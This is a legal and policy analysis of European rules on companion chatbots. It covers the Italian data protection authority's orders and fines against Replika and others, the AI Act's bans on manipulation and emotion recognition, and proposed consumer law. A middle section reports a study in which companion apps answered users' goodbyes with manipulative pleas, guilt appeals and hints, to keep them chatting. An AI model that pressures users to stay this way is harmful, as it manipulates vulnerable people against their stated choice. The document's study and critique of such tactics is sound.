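# European regulation of manipulative and emotionally humanlike AI, including the Replika case

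## What did Italy do about Replika, and on what legal grounds?

Companion chatbots are designed to act as a friend, partner, mentor or confidant. The two European Union laws most directly relevant to them are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act, which governs AI systems. Italy's action against the companion chatbot Replika, which began in 2023, is based entirely on the GDPR.

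Luka Inc., a San Francisco company, develops and runs Replika, which dates to 2017 according to Insurance Journal (2025). A user creates an avatar, talks to it by text or voice, and can set it up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. The replies come from a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting the likely next word. Luka marketed the app as a way to improve mood and emotional wellbeing, and promised help with calming anxiety, managing stress and "the search for love".

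The GDPR requires a company that uses personal data to have a legal basis, which must be one of six grounds such as consent or contract. The company must also tell people what it does with their data and collect no more than its purpose requires. The legal term for using data is "processing", which covers almost anything done with it, including storing a chat message or feeding it to a model. Each EU country has a data protection authority that can investigate companies, order changes, halt processing and impose fines. Italy's is the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), which also publishes as Garante privacy.

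The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mainly binds providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. It bans some kinds of manipulation and requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, so the Garante could not have applied it to Replika as the app stood in February 2023.

### The order of February 2023

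On 2 February 2023 the Garante's president signed an urgent order against Luka, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023). The order followed press reports about tests on the app, which had pointed to risks for minors and emotionally fragile people. The Garante then examined the app. Users had to give only a name, an email address and a gender to open an account. Even if a user said outright that they were a minor, the app did not block them, and the chatbot kept producing replies that the Garante considered clearly unfit for children. App store reviewers had also complained of sexual content.

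Replika's stated age limits were inconsistent. The two main app stores listed it for people over 17. Luka's terms of service barred children under 13 and required a parent's permission for other users under 18. Luka later told the Garante that the minimum age was 18.

One passage in the order does deal with emotional design. After listing the marketing claims about mood, anxiety and love, the Garante found in a single sentence that these features could increase the risks to vulnerable people, because they "can mostly be traced back to actions on an individual's mood". It drew no separate legal consequence from this finding.

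Luka's privacy policy disclosed so little about how the company used data, especially children's data, that the Garante could not tell which legal basis Luka relied on. The Garante could rule out the claim that Luka needed minors' data to perform a contract with them, because Italian law does not let minors enter a contract for a service of this kind, which involves handing over a great deal of personal data. It cited Articles 5, 6, 8, 9 and 25 of the GDPR.

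The order was legally a temporary limitation on processing the personal data of users in Italy, though people often call it a ban. A chatbot has to process a message to answer it, so in practice the order worked much like a ban, and Luka blocked both the app and the website in Italy. The limitation also covered adults, which the Garante justified by the complete lack of age checks and the other breaches it had found.

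### Six conditions for coming back

Luka asked the Garante to lift the order in March 2023 and again in April. It argued that it did not offer Replika to minors, that it based its processing on its contract with users, and that it did not use conversations for advertising. People tell companion chatbots about their health and sex lives, which are special categories of data with extra protection under Article 9 of the GDPR. Luka argued that users shared this information spontaneously and that doing so amounted to explicit consent.

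In June the company went further and offered to end sexual conversations for users in Italy. It proposed a free version and a paid one with romantic content, with the payment card serving as an extra age check.

On 22 June 2023 the Garante suspended the limitation on six conditions, which it later set out in its final decision, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka had to:

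1. show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they registered and before they entered the service;
2. put an age gate (a screen that asks for the user's age) on every registration page;
3. add a "cooling-off period", so that a minor whom the gate had refused could not simply type in another date of birth;
4. give users in Italy an easy way to exercise their data rights, such as seeing, correcting or deleting their data;
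5. submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly with software that analyses a user's language and blocks those who seem to be minors;
6. submit a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies, so that the chatbot would not repeat them.

The first four requirements were due by 28 July 2023, and the two plans were tied to the reopening. On 14 July, Luka wrote that it had met all six requirements and would activate the measures once it reactivated the service in Italy. Any reopening therefore came after that letter, but the Garante gave no date for it in the 2025 decision.

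None of the conditions changed what makes Replika a companion. Luka could still offer a virtual romantic partner and promise to improve users' moods. The only change to users' relationship with the chatbot was the end of sexual conversations in Italy, which Luka had volunteered.

### The decision of April 2025

The investigation continued, and on 27 February 2024 the Garante sent Luka formal charges. Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing. The final decision is dated 10 April 2025, and the Garante announced it on 19 May, along with a €5 million fine, in its press release *AI*. The Garante assessed Replika as it stood on 2 February 2023, the day of the urgent order, and found three groups of breaches.

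**Legal basis (Articles 5(1)(a) and 6).** A company has to choose a legal basis for each use of personal data before that use begins. Luka used personal data for two different purposes, which it called "Chatbot Interaction" and "Model Development". For the first, it used a person's messages to generate replies to that person. For the second, it used users' reactions (such as "love" or "offensive"), their satisfaction ratings and snippets of their conversations to improve its language model, after removing names and other identifiers and shuffling the snippets.

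During the investigation, Luka told the Garante that it relied on contract to process data for running the service and on legitimate interest to process data for developing its model. Legitimate interest lets a company process data for its own purposes if the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh them. In the privacy policy online in February 2023, however, Luka stated only that it processed data where the service required it, where the user had consented, or where it was "otherwise authorized" by law. It did not link these bases to specific operations, and it gave none for model development. Luka also produced an impact assessment that mentioned legitimate interest, but the document was undated, so it could not show that Luka had chosen this basis in time. It also omitted the balancing exercise that legitimate interest requires.

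This finding covers only Luka's failure to identify its legal bases by the relevant date. The Garante did not decide whether contract or legitimate interest could support a companion chatbot, or the training of a model on its conversations. It also accepted that Luka had since corrected this breach by rewriting the policy in February 2024.

**Transparency (Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13).** The privacy policy was available only in English, although Luka offered Replika in Italy. It did not make clear that Replika was for adults only, how long Luka kept data, or that chatting and model development were separate purposes for using it. Some of the policy was also misleading, as the Garante could show from Luka's own letters. Users read that they were consenting to a transfer of their data to the United States, but Luka told the Garante that no transfer in the legal sense took place. The policy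 could also suggest that the system made automated decisions about users, which Luka denied.

**Age checks (Articles 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1)).** Luka maintained that its mobile app had an age gate even before the order, but the Garante found no age verification, either at registration or during use. This lack of checks breached Article 5(1)(c), which limits a company to the data it needs for its purpose. Luka's stated purpose was a service for adults, so it did not need any of the data it held about children. Article 25(1) requires a company to build such limits into the design of its product, and Luka had not assessed beforehand what might happen if minors signed up.

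The Garante treated the breach as serious partly because of the emotional side of Replika. It wrote that the highly sensitive nature of the conversations, combined with the new technology, had exposed children to a particularly high risk. It also referred to foreign media reports that linked cases of self-harm to the chatbot.

The Garante dropped its allegation that Luka broke the rules on children's consent (Articles 6, 7 and 8), on the ground that Replika "was not, and is not, offered to minors". A company does not need a legal basis for processing that it is presumed not to carry out. The claim that Replika was not offered to minors is in tension with the 2023 order, in which the Garante cited terms of service that let under-18s use Replika with a parent's permission.

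The Garante retested Replika's age checks before its decision and found that they still had flaws. Users could change their date of birth after signing up without any further check, so a child who had lied about their age to register could later enter their real age and keep the account. Users could avoid the 24-hour cooling-off period by browsing in incognito mode and giving a different email address. The language analysis reacted only when users stated unambiguously that they were under 18, and then only asked them to confirm that they were over 18. Users could flag inappropriate replies, but the Garante could not tell what happened after they did. The privacy policy was still only in English. The Garante gave Luka thirty days to fix the age checks and the policy.

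None of the infringements the Garante found concerned manipulation or emotional design. The closest legal ground in the GDPR would probably have been fairness, which Article 5(1)(a) requires alongside lawfulness and transparency. In its formal ruling, the Garante declared breaches of lawfulness and transparency, but not of fairness. It had cited Article 9, on special categories of data, in its 2023 order but did not include it in the 2024 charges, so it never answered Luka's argument that people who confide in a chatbot thereby give explicit consent.

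The Garante opened a separate inquiry into model training at the time of the fine. It asked Luka what kinds of personal data had gone into the language model, how the company had assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymised the data or replaced identifiers with codes. The inquiry also covers whether Luka had any valid legal basis, a question the 2025 decision left open.

### Will the fine last?

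Luka has challenged the decision in court. In an undated note to its press release on the fine, the Garante describes the appeal as pending. A ruling on a different company shows one way such a fine can be overturned.

In November 2024 the Garante had fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. As with Luka, it charged the company with identifying no legal basis for training, having a poor privacy policy and not checking users' ages. It also charged OpenAI with failing to report a data breach to the Garante and failing to carry out an information campaign. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the whole decision because the Garante was no longer the competent authority when it issued the decision.

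The reason is the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. A company established in the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main establishment, even when its processing affects people elsewhere. If a company has no establishment in the EU, each national authority can act against it on its own territory. OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. It then set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish authority formally recognised as OpenAI's establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its sanction proceedings about three weeks before that recognition, and it issued the fine about nine months after it.

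The Garante argued that only ongoing breaches had passed to Ireland, and that it could still punish those that had ended before 15 February 2024. The court disagreed, relying on Opinion 8/2019 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, if a company acquires a main establishment in the EU while a case is pending, the case moves to the authority there, and competence can change until there is a final decision. The opinion describes the problem as one that "mainly" concerns continuing breaches, but the court read this as a description of where the problem usually arises, not as excluding finished breaches. The court also objected that, on the Garante's view, a judge would have to examine the nature of each breach before knowing whether the authority had any power to examine it.

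The court accepted this ground and did not consider OpenAI's other nine. It therefore did not address whether the legal basis for training was adequate or whether ChatGPT needed age checks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary from the day after the ruling, described the underlying findings as difficult to contest on the merits. At that point, the Garante had not seen the court's reasons and could not say whether it would appeal.

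Luka could benefit from this reasoning only if it had an establishment in the EU before 10 April 2025. In May 2023 it told the Garante that its single EU establishment was in the Netherlands, where staff took part in decisions about data and the language model. If that were right, the Dutch authority should have led the case from early on. The Garante rejected the claim for lack of evidence. Luka had not given the name or address of any Dutch company, supplied registration papers, or mentioned a Dutch office in any version of its privacy policy. Its terms of service described it as incorporated in Delaware and operating in San Francisco. OpenAI, by contrast, could show the court a letter from the Irish authority. Luka may still produce better evidence in its own case, and the Rome judgment would then matter a good deal. Without such evidence, the judgment probably helps the Garante slightly,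 because it leaves in place the rule that any national authority may act against a company with no EU base.

According to the same commentary, these cases can lead companies to change their practices even when the fine is later overturned. After the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks. Similarly, Luka blocked Italian users from Replika at once and had announced an age gate by the end of March 2023, two years before the fine.

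### The fine on Character.AI

The Garante's next fine on a chatbot of this kind was about 3% of what Luka has to pay. It concerned Character.AI, run by the US company Character Technologies, which lets users create virtual characters and chat with them. The Garante opened an investigation in November 2024 and fined the company €158,000 on 3 July 2026, according to *Italy*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of regulation.

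The grounds look familiar. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, a news agency report on the Garante's statement, lists gaps in the information given to users and weaknesses in age verification and in the safeguards for minors. It adds two points that the Garante had not held against Luka. Character Technologies had been late in assessing the risks of its data processing, and late in appointing a representative in the EU, whom a company with no establishment there must normally have. (Luka had appointed no representative either, on the strength of its supposed Dutch establishment. The Garante rejected the establishment but brought no charge over the representative.)

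Radiocor gives no reason for the amount. The Garante left the passages about the fine out of the published Luka decision, so readers cannot infer a reason by comparing the two cases. Digital Policy Alert's list of articles in the Character.AI case does not include Article 6, so the Garante does not seem to have found that the company lacked a legal basis, which was its first finding against Luka. Character.AI also had some form of age gate, while Replika had none in February 2023. Company size may also have mattered, since the GDPR ties the maximum fine partly to turnover. It is unclear whether these differences explain the thirtyfold gap between the fines.

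Character Technologies told the Garante that its age gate asked for a date of birth and should have turned away anyone under 16 in the European Economic Area. Mancino (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e minori, il Garante rafforza le tutele*, reports that in an April 2025 test, a would-be user from Italy declared an age of 15 and could still register. Mancino takes this to show the limits of self-declared age, but the test user had declared an age below the limit and the gate failed to enforce it. According to Mancino, the Garante's broader position is that asking for a date of birth is not enough because anyone can enter a false one. That is stricter than what it had required of Luka. Replika's gate also relied on a date that the user typed in, and in April 2025 the Garante objected to the ways around the gate but not to self-declaration itself.

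## When does European law forbid an AI to manipulate people?

The Garante remarked that Replika acted on its users' moods, but it drew no legal consequence from this. The AI Act deals with such influence directly by banning harmful manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) and the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b). Both bans are narrower than they sound, mainly because neither applies without significant harm.

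### The ban on manipulation

A company can break Article 5(1)(a) by placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, so the ban reaches both providers and deployers. The wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, breaks down into five conditions:

1. The system uses a subliminal technique (one that works beyond a person's consciousness) or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one.
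2. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
3. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

An AI system breaks this rule only if it meets every condition, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide to the bans by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A chatbot that meets only four of the conditions does not break the rule.

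The European Commission, the EU's executive, first proposed banning only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Without that change, the ban would hardly apply to chatbots, because users can read everything a chatbot writes to them.

### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

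Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Again, the ban applies only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. But an authority would not have to identify a manipulative technique or show that the system had impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

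This makes a case about children easier to bring than one about adults, since a child's vulnerability comes from age. The list does not include loneliness, although companies promote companion chatbots as a way to relieve it. Recital 29 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), part of the preamble that explains the articles, gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. A lonely or grieving adult who is not vulnerable in one of the listed ways would have to rely on the ban on manipulation.

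### Intent, persuasion and harm

The European Commission explains how it reads both bans in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). It approved a draft on 4 February 2025, and a later version is dated 29 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

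The word "purposefully" suggests that a company must intend to manipulate people, but other parts of the Act suggest otherwise. An effect on behaviour is enough even if nobody intended it, and under recital 29 the company need not have intended the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. Similarly, the European Commission considers that a technique can count if it objectively aims to undermine free choice, even if the system learned it from its training data. This matters for chatbots built on language models, because their developers do not write the replies and may not know why a model produces a particular one.

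The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion mainly by openness and respect for a person's autonomy. Persuasion may appeal to the emotions, but it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and lets people weigh it up. Manipulation is usually covert, often exploits psychological weaknesses, and tends to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense. Under Recital 29, common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not manipulative in themselves.

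This test is awkward to apply to companion chatbots. When a chatbot writes that it will miss its user, the user can see the emotional appeal but not whether the company benefits from it, for example because longer conversations bring in more advertising or subscriptions.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how vulnerable the people affected are, and whether small effects build up. One of its examples is a companionship app whose humanlike features and emotional cues make users attached, encourage addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour. The Commission therefore accepts that a companion chatbot can break the ban. But its example involves a risk to life, so it is unclear how the Commission would treat a case in which a user only spends more evenings with a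 chatbot than they would like.

### Dates and fines

Both bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy. That was two years after the Garante's urgent order against Luka. Authorities have been able to fine companies for breaking the bans since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, so a small developer of a companion app could face a far lower maximum than a large technology company. These rules and the conditions above are from the Act as adopted in 2024, before the 2026 amendments.

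Italy fined Luka and Character Technologies under the GDPR, so the fines don't show how an authority would apply either ban. More broadly, Roeingh wrote in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (October 2026) that EU law had until then regulated AI companions largely indirectly.

### A companion that resists a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides the best evidence for testing the ban on a real design. It studies what happens when a user says goodbye. Many users close the app without doing so, but across the three sets of conversations examined, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in the longest conversations. An app can detect from a farewell that the user is about to leave, and can respond before they do.

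The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two coders judged whether the companion's reply to the farewell was emotionally manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies were. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing and run as a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

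The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressed the user for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, described physically holding the user back, or ignored the goodbye.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

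| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Presses for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

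Every tactic kept people in the chat longer than the neutral goodbye did, and enjoyment did not explain the difference. People who received the hint stayed mainly out of curiosity, while anger helped explain why people wrote more after any of the manipulative replies. Guilt explained none of the effects, even for the reply that seems meant to cause it ("I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"). The researchers suggest that a single short chat may not create enough closeness for guilt to matter.

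De Freitas and colleagues compare these goodbye tactics to the "subliminal" techniques in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, but that seems wrong, since users can read the messages. The plea not to leave fits better as a manipulative or deceptive technique, because the chatbot claims a need that the company has no good reason to think is real, just as the user has decided to go. The hint at one more thing is harder to classify, because television series use cliffhangers in much the same way. Even so, when the researchers showed the replies to another 1,137 people, the participants rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

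There is good evidence that people took a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Jessie's replies were chosen at random, so the differences in the table must come from the replies, and people who got a neutral goodbye rarely wrote anything more. It is less clear that the distortion was "material", because the plea kept people about 26 seconds longer than the neutral goodbye, and the hint about 82 seconds longer.

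It is also doubtful that the replies appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening. These people could see a button for ending the chat and knew what they wanted to do. They seem to have found it socially awkward to leave, rather than to have lost their judgement. The argument for impairment is stronger for the hint, because users cannot know whether the promised remark is worth staying for until they have stayed.

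A case would most likely fail on the requirement of significant harm. An extra minute of conversation is not a significant harm, and the researchers did not measure psychological harm. Their participants were American adults who had known Jessie for 15 minutes. A third experiment found that the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, but this is little evidence of how it would affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. Recital 29 mentions harms that accumulate over time, but an authority relying on it would still have to attribute the harm to the manipulation rather than to the loneliness that led the user to the app.

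For a 14-year-old user, an authority could rely on Article 5(1)(b), which does not require proof that the AI impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision. The authority would still have to show significant harm, and the study included no minors.

### Is the harm threshold too high?

Critics object that gradual emotional dependence can fall outside both bans. Roeingh argues that Article 5 was not written with human-chatbot relationships in mind. Such dependence may develop without any single bad decision that an authority could point to. For example, someone might see their friends a little less each month.

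Manipulation is also hard to prove. The company holds the conversation logs and knows what it trained the model to do, while the authority has to establish what the user would have done without the manipulation. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* argues more broadly that existing digital rules have failed to prevent harm because enforcement is too complicated and slow. The farewell study suggests that researchers outside the companies can provide some of the evidence, since they measured how often the apps used these tactics and how well they worked. But an experiment that could show long-term psychological harm would take far longer and would be hard to justify ethically.

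The case for keeping the threshold is that a lower one would cover ordinary persuasion and companionship that people want. Advertisers and charities also appeal to emotion to change what people do. Earlier experiments by De Freitas and other colleagues found that AI companions reduced loneliness, so some of the attachment may be good for people. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, made a similar point about the EU's plans to regulate addictive design. It accused the Commission of confusing addiction with attention and engagement, and asked whether books and television would also count as addictive under a rule against "compulsive" or "excessive" use.

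This is a fair warning about rules that treat long use as a problem in itself, but it is less convincing against a rule about specific tactics. In the farewell study, people stayed longer without enjoying themselves more, and most of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave. Banning chatbots from pleading with users who have said goodbye would not affect the rest of the companionship. The AI Act has no such rule, but consumer law comes closer to one.

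### What consumer law adds

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort consumers' economic behaviour, meaning they lead people to a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. It also bans misleading and aggressive practices, and blacklists some practices as always unfair. None of these bans requires significant harm. Recital 29 of the AI Act confirms that the Act and the directive apply side by side.

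The blacklist includes one guilt appeal. A trader may not tell consumers that its job or livelihood will be in danger if they do not buy. A chatbot that begs a user to stay uses a similar tactic, but the blacklist does not cover it because the appeal is for the user's time, not their money. The directive's general rule might cover it if staying in a conversation counts as a transactional decision.

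On 11 November 2026 the Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the act would confirm that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. They say this reading of the current directive has emerged over the years, so an authority could probably already argue it.

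Article 10 of the proposal would also forbid any trader to design or operate an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The EU's Digital Services Act already contains a similarly worded ban, but it covers only online platforms. It is unclear whether a sentence in a conversation is part of an "interface", and a company would probably argue that it is not. The proposal would also widen the test for vulnerable consumers to include a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a person's judgement. That could cover bereavement, and perhaps severe loneliness, which the AI Act's list leaves out.

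An annex would ban certain manipulative designs in all circumstances, without proof of harm in each case. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on a leaked draft, lists ten of them. The closest to a manipulative farewell is repeatedly asking users to change a decision they have already made, so the ban might not cover a single plea.

A separate rule in the proposed Digital Fairness Act covers addictive features. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and another from the autumn of 2026, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that services would have to let users switch off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably be foreseen to do so. In the leaked draft, these included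 AI features that simulate a relationship to prolong use. It is hard to see how a companion chatbot would comply, since its product is a simulated relationship.

An off switch also relies on the user to use it. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but criticises it for leaving too much responsibility with users. The criticism seems especially apt for companion chatbots, because the people most attached to one are probably the least likely to switch off the features that attach them. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would instead require providers of companions that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh points out that it is unclear how a provider could test for a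 harm that may emerge only over time.

Consumer policy and the AI Act also treat users' lost time differently. The Commission estimates that the Digital Fairness Act and its accompanying proposals would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time. If an AI manipulates a user into staying after they say goodbye, the extra minutes would therefore count as a loss in consumer policy, but they would almost certainly not amount to significant harm under the AI Act.

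The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. When the Commission published it, neither the Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had taken a position. The German government had already objected in October that the case for turning the directive into a regulation had not been proven well enough. If the law passes, it would apply 12 months after entering into force. The Commission could then itself fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread cross-border breaches.

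## When may an AI system read people's emotions?

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Unlike the bans on manipulation, it does not require significant harm, so an employer that scored its staff's moods by camera would break the rule even if nobody was harmed. The ban does not apply in other settings, which is where most people talk to companion chatbots.

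### Work and education

The ban applies to companies that sell such a system and to employers and schools that use it. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission interprets "workplace" and "educational institution" broadly. A workplace can be a shop floor, a car or a video call, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. An educational institution can be public or private, serve any age group and teach online. The ban does not apply when someone chooses to use a language app that reads their emotions, but it does when a school requires its students to use the same app.

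The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The European Commission limits therapeutic uses to medical devices with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. It accepts emotion recognition that assists employees or students with autism, but not systems that detect burnout or depression among staff. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft. An employer could monitor the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but could not use the data to assess that person's work.

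The guidelines also allow emotion recognition for training, for example for student actors, as long as the results do not affect anyone's grades or career. Article 5(1)(f) has no exception for training, so an employer or school that relies on the guidelines' exception is taking a risk.

### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning personal data derived from their physical, physiological or behavioural traits. The GDPR counts such data as biometric only if it can identify a particular person. The AI Act does not require this, so software that infers anger from an anonymous caller's voice uses biometric data under the Act.

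The ban itself refers to AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person", without mentioning emotion recognition systems or biometric data. Taken alone, those words would cover a program that searches employees' emails for signs of resentment. The European Commission nevertheless interprets the ban as limited to biometric data, to keep it consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The Court of Justice could disagree, which would extend the ban to inferring emotions from text at work and in education.

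On the Commission's reading, the outcome depends on what the system analyses and what it concludes:

| Input | Outside the definition | Inside the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | Inferring a mood from the words | Inferring a mood from the rhythm of the keystrokes |
| Voice | Detecting that someone has raised their voice | Inferring that they are angry |
| Face | Counting how often someone smiles | Concluding that they are happy |
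| Bodily signals | Detecting pain or fatigue | Inferring sadness from heart rate |

A company cannot escape the definition by claiming that its system detects an angry "attitude" instead of anger.

### Banned, high-risk or neither

The Act bans an emotion recognition system if it is meant for work or education and neither exception applies. All other emotion recognition systems are high-risk, a class of AI that the Act allows under strict conditions. Their providers will have to manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. If a system falls outside the definition, reading emotions does not itself create these duties for its provider, though other parts of the Act may still apply.

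The high-risk rules do not yet apply to these systems. A 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards providers can follow to show compliance were late, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The standards bodies had missed two deadlines, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers biometrics and mentions a grace period for older systems. A system already on the market by that date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

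Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required deployers to inform people exposed to an emotion recognition system that it is operating. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines on the Act's transparency duties that deployers must do so no later than the first exposure, and that they must inform children too. For a computer game that records players' faces to capture their emotions, a pop-up before the game is enough. The notice does not have to give the reason for the analysis, although data protection law may require that. Giving notice does not make an unlawful system lawful.

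Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Until December 2027, Article 50's notice requirement is the only duty in the AI Act that specifically concerns emotion recognition outside work and education.

### Four cases

A call centre may not score its staff's voices with software that infers emotions such as anger or enthusiasm. The company could use the same software for an employee's own training only under the Commission's generous reading of the Act, and only if the results never reached the people who decide on pay and promotion.

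**The call centre uses the same tool on its customers.** This is allowed but high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give a nearly identical example: software that judges from a caller's tone, pitch and volume whether they are satisfied, or whether to pass them to a human agent. The company must tell callers about the tool and exclude its own staff's voices from the analysis. It is less clear whether the company may rank its agents by how angry their customers sound. The ban probably would not apply, because the software would infer only the customers' emotions, even though the employees would bear the consequences.

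The European Commission considers it prohibited for schools to use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. It accepts eye-tracking software that checks where students look during an online exam, because that software doesn't infer emotions. A school that uses cameras to track attention could therefore argue that it may record whether pupils are facing the board, but not that it may use those observations to infer that a pupil is bored or anxious.

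**A companion chatbot infers its user's mood.** Suppose a user types that they can't face going to work tomorrow, and the chatbot responds more gently. It has inferred distress from words alone, so it is not an emotion recognition system. The ban, the high-risk rules and the duty to inform under Article 50(3) do not apply, even if the company keeps a record of the user's moods for years. The GDPR would still apply to that record, and the bans on manipulation might apply to how the company used it.

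If the user switches to a voice call and the app infers from their trembling voice that they are upset, it is now using biometric data. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that language-based AI companions are not specifically classed as high-risk, but that some could be if they are intended to read emotions from voice or video calls. It also treats a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood as high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the results. A companion's developer could therefore hardly avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that the app reads emotions only for the user's benefit. The app would still be legal, because a user's home is neither a workplace nor a school. If an employer gave the same app to its staff to support their wellbeing, the ban would apply.

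The developer has a better argument about purpose. Some voice chatbots process sound directly and may respond to a sad tone without labelling the user as sad. Their developers could claim that the purpose is conversation and any sensitivity to emotion is a by-product. That claim would be hard to maintain for an app advertised as knowing how its users feel. The draft guidelines do not settle the point. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

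### Can software tell what people feel?

In recital 44, the legislators gave two kinds of reasons for the ban. One is scientific. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does not always express an emotion the same way. The recital lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as weaknesses of emotion recognition.

In psychology, the idea that a scowl shows anger is reliable if angry people usually scowl, specific if people rarely scowl for other reasons, and generalisable if both hold across different groups and situations. As evidence of the doubts, the European Commission cites *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), in which the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues review research on facial movements. The review found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they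 often express anger in other ways, and a scowl often means something else, such as concentration.

Better cameras would not solve this problem, because software could measure a scowl perfectly and still be wrong about whether the person is angry. Information about the situation might help. The review is weaker evidence against reading emotions from voices, because it was about faces.

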